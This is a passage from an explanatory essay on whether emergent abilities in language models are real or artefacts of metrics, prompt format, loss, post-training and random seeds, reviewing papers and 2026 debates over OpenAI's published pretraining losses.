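If harsh metrics create jumps, they should be able to create one where nobody has seen any. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on networks that process images, where they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities.

They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it, on a standard set of photographs. The average error in the rebuilt pictures fell smoothly as the networks got larger. They then defined a new metric, the share of pictures whose error was below a fixed cutoff. With certain cutoffs, the score stayed flat and then rose steeply. They got similar curves from networks that recognise handwritten characters and digits. Accuracy on single images rose gradually, but the curve started flat and then climbed when a network got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly.

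This proves that a metric can produce a jump in a network that is improving steadily. It doesn't show how often that happened with language models, because the researchers chose the cutoffs to get the effect. They write that nothing in their paper should be read as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### What rescoring left over

Wei and colleagues had rescored some of their own tasks a year earlier, with more mixed results. The loss improved while the usual score was flat, but on three tasks the loss trend changed at the point where the score began to rise sharply, and some jumps remained even when answers received partial credit.

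The partial-credit result is the weaker half of this evidence. Two of the metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, score an answer by the word sequences it shares with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues ran simulations in which a slight increase in the error per token made both scores drop sharply. BLEU takes a geometric mean over sequences of one, two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence scores zero, even if it perfectly copies a three-word reference. A jump that remains under BLEU may therefore still be an effect of how the metric scores partly correct answers.

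The bend in the loss is harder to explain as an effect of measurement, because the loss has no cutoff and does not multiply probabilities across tokens. In his later reply to critics, Wei points to a task in which models transcribe text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss has a large kink that breaks the trend. On a task with modified arithmetic, he describes the loss as only slightly smoother than the score. He also mentions tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. Steady improvement on every token could not produce that pattern under exact match, since *p*<sup>n</sup> never falls when *p* rises.

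On the multiple-choice tasks, the evidence of hidden progress is doubtful. Wei and colleagues found that as models grew, the loss fell on the wrong options as well as the right one. The larger models were giving less extreme probabilities, which reduces the average loss on every option.

Continuous metrics such as loss and Brier score can improve a lot even when a model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that knows nothing about a set of two-option questions and gives a probability of 0.9 to a random option each time has an accuracy of 50%, an average loss of 1.20 and a Brier score of 0.82. A larger model that also knows nothing, but gives each option 0.5, has the same accuracy, but its loss is 0.69 and its Brier score is 0.50. On all three of Wei's multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of the right and wrong options eventually diverged at a certain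 scale, and accuracy rose there.

The same worry applies to the LaMDA jumps that disappeared under the Brier score. Part of the smooth improvement could have come from models becoming less overconfident. A better check would be to plot how far the right option's probability exceeds the other options' probabilities.

Later work has found more cases that continuous metrics do not smooth out. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports a threshold on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam, that remains under the Brier score. Zhao and colleagues found that separate clusters of training runs persist under a continuous metric. Schaeffer and colleagues' result therefore still explains some jumps, but not all of them.

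### A smooth curve can hide an abrupt change

Even if rescoring gives a smooth curve, the models may still have changed abruptly, because an average can hide a large change in one of its parts.

Suppose a model answers a question that needs ten tokens. It gets each of the first nine right 80% of the time, but the tenth depends on carrying a digit, and it gets that one right only 10% of the time. A somewhat larger model has learned to carry and gets the tenth token right 90% of the time, but is no better on the other nine. Exact match rises from 1.3% to 12%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.7 to 1.9. In the previous section's worked example, tripling the model's size would produce the same reduction in wrong tokens with no new skill, so a graph of edit distance would not reveal that the larger model had learned to carry.

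Choosing the metric after seeing the curve is also a problem. If scores rise with every increase in size, a researcher can always stretch the vertical axis until the curve is a straight line, or add a cutoff that turns it into a step. The choice of metric therefore needs a reason that does not depend on the shape of the curve. Edit distance has one, since Schaeffer and colleagues derived its behaviour from the error per token before they scored any answers. Exact match has one too, because people who ask for a sum want the right number. Edit distance can help to show whether the models improved below the threshold, and exact match shows when they became useful.

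### Sampling until a success

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, looked for hidden progress without changing the metric. They argue that a smooth substitute reveals too little about the score people care about, so they still required a fully correct answer but measured very small success rates.

Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question again and again, drawing each answer at random from its own probabilities, until *r* answers have passed. If this takes *K* attempts, the estimated pass rate is

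$$\text{PU} = \frac{r}{K}$$

A model that first succeeds on its 40,000th attempt gets a score of 1 in 40,000, where an ordinary test would record zero. To limit the computation, the researchers set *r* to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts.

Stopping at the first success makes the estimated success rate noisy and, on average, too high. The average estimate is about nine times the true rate when that rate is 1 in 10,000, and nearly five times when it is 1 in 100. Because the overestimate is worse at lower rates, it would understate the small models' progress, but it could also distort the exact shape of a curve.

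Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They tested the models on programming problems (HumanEval) and two BIG-bench tasks, working out dates and guessing a film from emojis. Pass rates, the smallest around 1 in 100,000, rose steadily with model size. When they plotted ln(−ln PU) against ln *N*, where PU is the pass rate and *N* is model size, the points lay close to a straight line, as the product formula predicts.

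They then used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the pass rates of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. They made one forecast by fitting a single curve to the whole test, and another by fitting a separate curve to each question. For questions that were too hard for the small models, the second forecast also used the loss on the correct answer.

| Task | Training data | Measured | Single curve | Curve per question |
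|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming | Code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Films from emojis | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the forecast was off by 0.05% of the measured value. On the emoji task, the same method was off by 19%. All the forecasts were also for a model only 1.6 times the size of the largest one used in the fit.

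The result still matters for the emoji task, which Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent with PaLM. Models far too small to show any ability on an ordinary test were improving at it in a regular way. But the largest model in the experiment still failed more than 99.7% of the time. Hu and colleagues have not shown that the same trend continues through the range where scores rise steeply, and they leave larger models to future work.

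### Curves that still bent upward

Even at this resolution, not every task followed the straight line. Hu and colleagues also ran eight BIG-bench tasks, with only 20 questions each, on "unnatural in-context learning". A model sees four solved examples that follow an unusual rule, such as an odd date format, and has to apply the rule to a new case. On five of the tasks, the pass rate rose smoothly but faster and faster, more steeply than any single power law allows. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to tell how the pass rate grew.

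The researchers call this accelerated emergence, and they prove that a chain of reasoning steps cannot explain it. Suppose that each step *i* succeeds with probability exp(−*c*<sub>i</sub>*N*<sup>−α<sub>i</sub></sup>). The whole chain then satisfies

$$-\ln(\text{PU}) = \sum_i c_i N^{-\alpha_i}$$

The steps that improve fastest soon contribute almost nothing to the sum, so the slowest steps limit the model's performance. Progress on this scale therefore slows as models grow, which is the opposite of what the five tasks show.

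Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a network may contain several circuits, or parts that can each solve the problem in their own way, and that the best one determines the pass rate. A circuit that starts out worse but improves faster will eventually overtake the others, and progress speeds up when it does. A formula with two circuits fitted the data better than a single power law, which is not surprising because it has twice as many free parameters. They describe their own check of the idea as superficial.

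GPT-3's three-digit addition scores, described in the previous section, show the same kind of bend. So even when a more precise test shows that small models are improving, there can still be an acceleration that compounding does not explain.

Wei and colleagues had listed unnatural in-context learning as a smoothly improving task, but it did not follow the simple law in Hu and colleagues' tests, while a task labelled emergent did. Labels based on the shape of an accuracy curve seem to be a poor guide to how underlying performance scales.

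### Examples in the prompt

Most tests in the 2022 catalogue put solved examples in the prompt, so a model needed both the skill being tested and the ability to learn a task from examples, which researchers call in-context learning. A jump in scores could come from an improvement in either. Berti and colleagues note that people in the media often treat "emergent abilities" and in-context learning as the same thing.

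In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) ran more than 1,000 experiments on models with and without solved examples in the prompt, and with and without prior training on following instructions. When models had neither, nearly all the supposed emergent abilities disappeared. They concluded that the abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. They regard instruction training as a way of getting a model to use in-context learning without being shown examples.

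In-context learning could explain many of the jumps, but GPT-3's arithmetic results suggest that it isn't the only ability involved. If it were, all tasks should start to improve sharply at about the same model size within a family. GPT-3 improved sharply on three-digit sums at a smaller size than on longer ones, and the largest GPT-3 model could solve a third of three-digit sums with no examples in the prompt.

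The account also leaves open whether in-context learning itself appears abruptly. The eight unnatural tasks were designed to isolate this ability, and performance on five of them accelerated with scale. Lu and colleagues may be right that many abilities reduce to in-context learning, but it might still develop in a way that is hard to predict from small models.

### Demands that weigh more on small models

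Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with children. A toddler may fail a test because the question is confusing, not because the child lacks the ability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such extra demands do more harm to small models than to large ones. (Jennifer Hu is not the Hu of PassUntil.)

They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families, with a more and a less demanding version of four tasks. In two of them, a model either had to produce the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. One used puzzles with grids of digits. The other used trick questions such as this: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? (It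 costs $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first.)

In the remaining tasks, the researchers compared asking a model about language with measuring its probabilities directly. For word prediction, they measured the probability of the last word of a passage, either directly or after asking the model which word was most likely to come next. For grammar, they either compared the probabilities of "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" or asked the model which sentence was more correct.

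The less demanding version generally gave better results, and the gap tended to narrow as models grew. This narrowing was statistically significant for the digit puzzles (*p* = 0.009), word prediction (*p* = 0.005) and, just barely, grammar (*p* = 0.046), but not for the trick questions. The exception was the Pythia models, whose gaps hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank suspect this is because Pythia had about a tenth as much training data. They also tested ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the digit puzzles and word prediction, and found that the gap also changed significantly during training.

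The comparison is biased for the digit puzzles. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) for an accuracy *a*. A model that knows nothing will still pick the right option some of the time, but it will almost never produce the right answer. As its accuracy in producing answers approaches zero, the gap goes to infinity. Such a model therefore seems to have a lot of hidden knowledge, and the gap will tend to shrink once a model starts to get answers right. Word prediction does not have this problem, because both versions measure the probability of the same word. I think it is the best evidence here that asking small models questions can hide what they know.

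Hu and Frank conclude that the scale at which an ability appears depends on both the test and the model's capacity to cope with the test's demands. That fits the measurement explanation, but models also have to learn this capacity, and they could acquire it suddenly.

### Answering with a letter

On a multiple-choice exam, for example, a tester can list the options as A, B, C and D and compare the probabilities the model gives to the four letters. In the cloze format, the tester instead leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities of the answers themselves, usually with a correction for length. To do well with letters, a model has to know the answer and also connect it to the right letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls this connection symbol binding and reports that models differ greatly in how well they do it.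 *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats choosing an answer and binding it to a letter as two separate stages of computation.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, compared the letter and cloze formats on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored close to chance with letters but above chance with cloze. The strongest models scored higher with letters than with cloze. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, for example, got 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze.

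They also followed one model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training. For roughly the first 400 billion tokens, its MMLU score was at chance when it had to answer with a letter, although its cloze score was already above chance. The letter score then rose sharply and overtook the cloze score, which levelled off.

MMLU was one of the main examples of a sharp jump in 2022, and testers almost always have models answer it with letters. If testers instead use whichever format suits each model better, as Gu and colleagues recommend, there is no long flat stretch at 25%, the score expected from guessing. Pythia scores 31% with 1 billion parameters and 38% with 6.7 billion. Llama 2 scores 46% with 7 billion and 56% with 13 billion. These models differ in training data as well as size, so they do not form a proper scaling curve, but even the smallest scores clearly above the guessing level. At least part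 of the jump on MMLU was therefore a jump in the ability to answer with letters.

It might also explain why the Brier score did not remove the threshold on MMLU. A model that cannot use the answer letters may give each one a probability of about a quarter, however much it knows. Its Brier score then stays near 0.75, and a continuous metric applied to the letters will look as flat as accuracy.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can answer multiple-choice questions by letter, using questions that require almost no knowledge. For example, the model is told that corn is yellow, then asked what colour corn is and given four lettered options. All the fully trained models in the study got every question right when they could write the colour itself. On the lettered version, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model went from near chance to nearly 100%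 between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. At those checkpoints it still did poorly on harder exams.

So when the format changes, the jump in knowledge of the exam subjects disappears, but a jump in something else remains. That jump may also be partly an effect of scoring. The 105 colour questions are all about equally hard, so once a model gives the right letter a small lead, nearly all of them could pass the cutoff for a correct answer together. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the lead kept growing long after accuracy was high. They measured the change over training, and it might be less sharp across models of different sizes.

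Format still matters for newer models, but its effect no longer depends only on model size. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Mistral families without showing them solved examples. The table gives average accuracy for five of its eight tests.

| Test | Letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
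| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| WinoGrande (what an ambiguous word refers to) | 58.1% | 65.6% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| HellaSwag (how a story continues) | 34.4% | 70.8% |

Letters work better for exam questions, some of which make sense only if the model can see all the options ("Which of the following…"), while cloze works better when the task is to continue a text. On HellaSwag, where guessing earns 25%, someone who only tried letters would think these models could barely do the task. Including up to ten solved examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps between the formats but didn't always close them. Neither format gives the true score for every test, so a jump in one should be checked against the other.

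The letter format has become standard for MMLU. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a later OLMo generation, uses only letters there because all the models it compares do much better that way. But small models can still score near chance for a long time. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a 1.9-billion-parameter model scored about 26% on MMLU throughout its first trillion training tokens, then climbed to about 33% over the next 200 billion, although the mixture of training data had not changed. Its C-Eval score rose from 27% to 36% over the same stretch. The developers cannot yet explain these gains. They look a lot like what happened when OLMo learned to use letters, and cloze scores from the same checkpoints would show whether the model could already identify the right answers before its letter-format scores rose.

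## Comparing models by prediction loss instead of size

The Index model had 1.9 billion parameters throughout its training, so its size can't explain why its exam scores eventually rose. A chart of scores against size usually includes each model only once, at the end of training, so it doesn't show changes like this one.

Size also predicts performance poorly when models come from different developers. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training computation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues attribute this to more training tokens and better data filtering, and propose comparing models by pretraining loss instead of size.

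A common form of scaling law shows what difference this makes. It has one term for the number of parameters, *N*, and another for the number of training tokens, *D*:

$$L(N, D) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Suppose that an ability appears once the loss is 0.5 above the floor *L*<sub>∞</sub>. A large model might reach that loss with a size term of 0.1 and a data term of 0.4, and a small model with a size term of 0.4 and a data term of 0.1. If both exponents are 0.3, the small model has about a hundredth of the parameters and was trained on about a hundred times as much text. On a chart against size, the ability seems to appear at two very different scales, but on a chart against loss, the two models are at the same point. If a model's size term alone is above 0.5, no amount of data will bring the loss low enough. When all the models in a family are trained on the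 same amount of text, as GPT-3's were, the ability would appear at a threshold in size even if it depended only on loss.

Xia and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, testing checkpoints of six OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The models shared training data and a tokenizer, so their perplexities are comparable. On 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, models with equal perplexity did about equally well regardless of size. Perplexity predicted the models' behaviour better than size or computation did.

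The OPT comparison lacks smaller models where they matter most, at the lowest perplexities, which only the largest model reached. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the larger ones passed the smaller ones' best perplexity partway through training. If an ability appeared only at the lowest perplexities, the comparison can't show whether it required a model of that size.

### Four tests with one threshold

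Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million, 540 million, 1 billion, 1.5 billion, 3 billion, 6 billion or 32 billion parameters. They trained some of the small models for much longer, which let them compare sizes over a wider range of losses. All the models had the same architecture, tokenization and training text, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. The researchers then tested the models on six kinds of task in each language, using twelve tests in total.

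| Task | English test | Chinese test | Metric | Scores as loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Exact match | Rise from the start |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Accuracy | Rise from the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | Accuracy | Rise from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Accuracy | Rise from the start |
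| Exams | MMLU | C-Eval | Accuracy | Stay at chance until a loss of about 2.2 |
| Word problems in mathematics, with steps written out | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | Exact match | Stay at chance until a loss of about 2.2 |

The main evidence comes from long training runs of three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The two smaller models were each trained on 3 trillion tokens, and the largest on 2.5 trillion. The researchers tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and plotted its score against its loss. On each test, checkpoints from all three models fell along the same curve. On the exams and word problems, the models began scoring above chance at about the same loss.

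Developers usually make the parameter adjustments smaller towards the end of training, which improves the result, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run isn't quite equivalent to a finished model. Du and colleagues therefore trained another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens, and scheduled the adjustments to shrink by the end of each run. Models with equal loss again had roughly equal scores. But these models all stayed close to chance on the exams and word problems, so the evidence for the threshold comes from only three runs, one at each size.

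Du and colleagues also read losses and scores off Meta's published graphs for four LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Most of the points again lay on one curve, except that during the first tenth of its training, the largest model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suggest that smoothing in Meta's graphs may have distorted these early points. The graphs covered question answering and common sense, so they could confirm the link between loss and scores but not the threshold on exams and word problems.

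### Could the tests have created the threshold?

Tests with a threshold use the same metrics as tests without one. TriviaQA and GSM8K both use exact match, and RACE and MMLU both use multiple-choice accuracy, yet only GSM8K and MMLU have a long flat stretch. Small samples are also unlikely to explain the flat stretch, at least for MMLU, because the full exam has about 14,000 questions, enough to detect a score one percentage point above chance.

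For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also tried two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Both showed the threshold. The Brier score was improving before the threshold, but that can happen when a model just becomes less overconfident. The probability of the right answer is a better check. If a model's predictions on four-option questions are unrelated to the right answers, this probability averages 0.25 whether the model gives every option equal probability or puts all the probability on one option.

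The models may still have learned some of the exam answers without yet being able to use the answer letters, like OLMo early in its training. Continuous metrics do not remove that problem. RACE scores are some evidence against this explanation, because they rose from the start even though Du and colleagues describe the RACE prompts as similar to MMLU's, with solved examples followed by a multiple-choice question. They suspect that the exams are harder because RACE provides a passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires wide knowledge. Running a version of MMLU without lettered options on the same checkpoints would have been a more direct test.

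Having to pick an answer letter cannot explain the flat scores on the word problems, because models write out a solution to those. Compounding errors could, since one wrong step usually spoils the answer. But if exam scores were flat because of the letters and word-problem scores were flat because of compounding errors, it would be a coincidence for both to start improving at the same loss. The shared threshold is therefore evidence for a common cause in the models.

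The threshold shared by the four tests is weaker evidence than it might seem, because GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K and the two exams are closely related. Scores on the GSM8K word problems may also have started to improve earlier than scores on the exams. Du and colleagues report rank correlations between score and loss, where −1 means that a lower loss always came with a higher score. The correlation was −0.98 for GSM8K and −0.80 for MMLU, one of the exams. If scores on both tests had been random over the same stretch of training, GSM8K's correlation should have been weaker than it was. GSM8K scores may have been rising slowly before the threshold, or MMLU scores may have been noisier after it.

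### A bend in the curve

A model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 32 billion began to score above chance at the same loss. This result counts against the idea that size itself sets the threshold.

Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" once loss falls below 2.2. The curve bends at this threshold but has no break, so it does not show a sudden leap in ability.

The result also doesn't explain what changed in the models. Du and colleagues found that some documents in the training text have much higher losses than others. They also note that a model may do worse on a task than its pretraining loss suggests if the training text contained nothing similar. Since every model was trained on the same text, an average loss of 2.2 could be the point where the models became good enough at predicting the small part of it that helps with exams and word problems. With a different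 mixture of text, the threshold might be different, or one test might start to improve long before another.

Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This improves on Wei's definition by accounting for small models that have trained for a long time. But under both definitions, an emergent ability could still be predictable from some other measurement of the weaker models. Researchers can test this directly by forecasting scores from loss.

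### OpenAI connects abilities to loss

In November 2026, OpenAI applied the same idea to models far more capable than any that Du and colleagues trained. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexities of its base models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is another name for loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that other techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data.

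overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. A Chinese report, 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, describes the abilities that Pachocki connects with them. The middle column converts each loss into the model's typical probability for the right token, e<sup>−L</sup>.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
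| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in advanced mathematics and computer security |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving mathematical problems that had long been open |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further abilities, not yet known |

The improvements in prediction look small next to the differences in what the models could do. One possible reason is that nobody knows the floor for this data, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes almost half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3. According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledges that the floor is unknown and suggests that small reductions near it could bring large gains in intelligence.

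OpenAI's list is much weaker evidence about sharp jumps than Du's experiment. It covers only 13 models, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR. It also has no curve for any single task. To know whether the ability to solve open problems appeared abruptly near 0.76, researchers would have to give the same problems to earlier models and measure even very low success rates. A steady rise from one success in a million attempts to one in ten could produce the same row in the table.

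The list also dates each ability by when people noticed it, which may be late, as it was with GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning. An ability may therefore exist at a higher loss than the one OpenAI assigns to it. It may also require a lower loss than the assigned one when models have only pretraining, because the models that solved famous problems had further training and could work for a long time on each problem.

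Pachocki chose the thresholds after the abilities had appeared. If loss falls over the years while models learn to do more, one can always order the abilities by loss, even if something else produced them. A convincing test would require predicting the loss at which a specific ability will appear. Models have not yet reached the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but Pachocki has not said which abilities to expect there, so almost any impressive result would fit.

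Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of AI, responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on the axis (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). This is a fair objection to treating OpenAI's list as a successful forecast. But the fact that no one predicted this does not prove that no one could have, especially since outsiders had never seen the losses. Someone with access to all the base models might have found early signs of the later abilities.

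### A jump over time may not be a jump over loss

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

The loss would take nearly two years to fall from 0.80 to 0.76 at the earlier rate, but takes about three months at the later one. Even if each ability depended smoothly on loss, several could improve so quickly in 2026 that they would seem to the public to have arrived suddenly. We can therefore infer little from a jump over time about how abilities change with loss.

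In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that the break in the calendar trend may simply reflect a backlog of improvements arriving at once. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless a better one is found. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which could show how much of the faster fall came from extra computation and how much from better methods.

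The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but accepts it is possible, noting that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small test set is less of a problem when comparing two models on the same text than when estimating one model's loss, because a difficult passage raises both models' losses. But a few kinds of passage could still account for much of the difference.

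OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published losses correct for this. Suppose a text has 300 tokens and a model's average loss on them is 0.90, for a total of 270. If the new method divides the same text into 270 longer tokens, an equally good model will have an average loss of 1.00. An uncorrected change would hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the early part of OpenAI's curve too flat. It would not explain a rapid fall in 2026 unless the method changed again.

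Ord's more specific concern was that the test data came from OpenAI's own codebase. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their losses on code could fall faster than their general ability rises. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared perplexities on code, web text and a mixture of other material for 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The perplexities correlated strongly, and the main result hardly depended on which one Ivanov used. That makes the concern less serious, though OpenAI's data could behave differently.

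Results on individual datasets agreed less well in Ivanov's tests. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) had built a benchmark called Paloma because perplexity on one kind of text may not apply to others. It measures how well a model predicts text in 546 separate domains, from programming languages to discussion groups. OpenAI's figure is for one private collection of code. Nobody outside the company can test another model on it, or check whether the 2026 models improved as quickly on text closer to the mathematics in Pachocki's list.

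### The same loss with very different abilities

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, responded in December 2026 with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards good results. Pachocki had proposed that developers hold back at agreed limits, based on loss and other measures, until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for such limits.

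Kaplan's evidence compares loss with AECI, an overall capability index that Anthropic uses internally. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The index rises by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, according to oaoage, but score 130, 133 and 140.

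These figures do not contradict Du and colleagues, who compared models after pretraining alone and kept the training text fixed. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 supports the link between loss and ability, since OpenAI had not trained either model to reason at length before answering, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher. But the figures do undermine the idea that a given loss determines what a finished model can do. Pachocki's thresholds for mathematics and computer security describe finished models, so they would probably have been at different losses if OpenAI had used less reinforcement learning or started using it earlier.

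It is less clear whether reinforcement learning gave o1 and o3 new abilities or made existing ones easier to use. Pachocki's view that later methods harness the base model suggests that much of the ability was already there. In that case, ordinary tests underestimated the base model, as a bad prompt can. If reinforcement learning instead added procedures that the base model lacked, the loss did not reflect a real change. Equal losses are compatible with both accounts. Repeated sampling from the base model could help distinguish them by showing whether it ever solved the same problems.

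Ivanov estimated how much progress a comparison at equal loss leaves out. The study covered 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all trained to reason before answering. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, corrected for differences in tokens. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%.

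Release date is a rough substitute for everything that improved after pretraining, and Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' private models. But loss leaves out roughly half the progress, so a change in post-training could bend a capability curve without any bend in the loss.

Something like this may have happened when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress from around the time when developers expanded reinforcement learning, let models write out long reasoning and gave them more computation for each answer. Because these changes came together, their effects are hard to separate. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration, so even a break in overall progress can depend on the test. That measure used a set of unusual machine-learning problems and allowed only five attempts at working code and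 no external tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist adds that the break came at different times for different companies. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both breaks might mark when each company began using large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, they resulted from a change in training method rather than from reaching a critical size or loss.

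In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but two capability indexes, including Epoch's, showed no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that could explain the gap, which is that models may differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, while a difficult task may require thousands of tokens that build on one another. A model could therefore become much better at predicting single tokens without improving as much at difficult tasks. METR presented the hypothesis in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

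## Training the same model many times

Researchers usually train only one model for each point on the chart, whether they plot scores against size or loss. GPT-3's addition curve and Du and colleagues' threshold are both based on one run at each size. The practice is still common. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which tests the effect of training on artificial data before ordinary text, relies mainly on single runs because more would cost too much. Its three runs of one 3-billion-parameter model, each with a different seed, had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

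One training run isn't enough if some runs learn a skill and others, identical except for the random seed, don't, rather than differing only by half a point.

### What luck would do to a scaling curve

Suppose a training run either fails to learn a skill and scores 5%, or learns it and scores 90%. Larger models are more likely to learn it, with chances of 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing sizes. The average score over many runs then rises steadily, from 13.5% to 30.5%, 56% and 81.5%, although each individual run scores either 5% or 90%.

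A researcher who trains only one model at each size may see a sharp jump. For example, the chance of a jump between the second and third sizes is the chance that the first two runs fail and the last two succeed, which is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 34%.

| Result of the four runs | Probability |
|---|---|
| One jump, between the first and second sizes | 14.6% |
| One jump, between the second and third sizes | 34.0% |
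| One jump, between the third and fourth sizes | 22.7% |
| A larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded | 24.6% |
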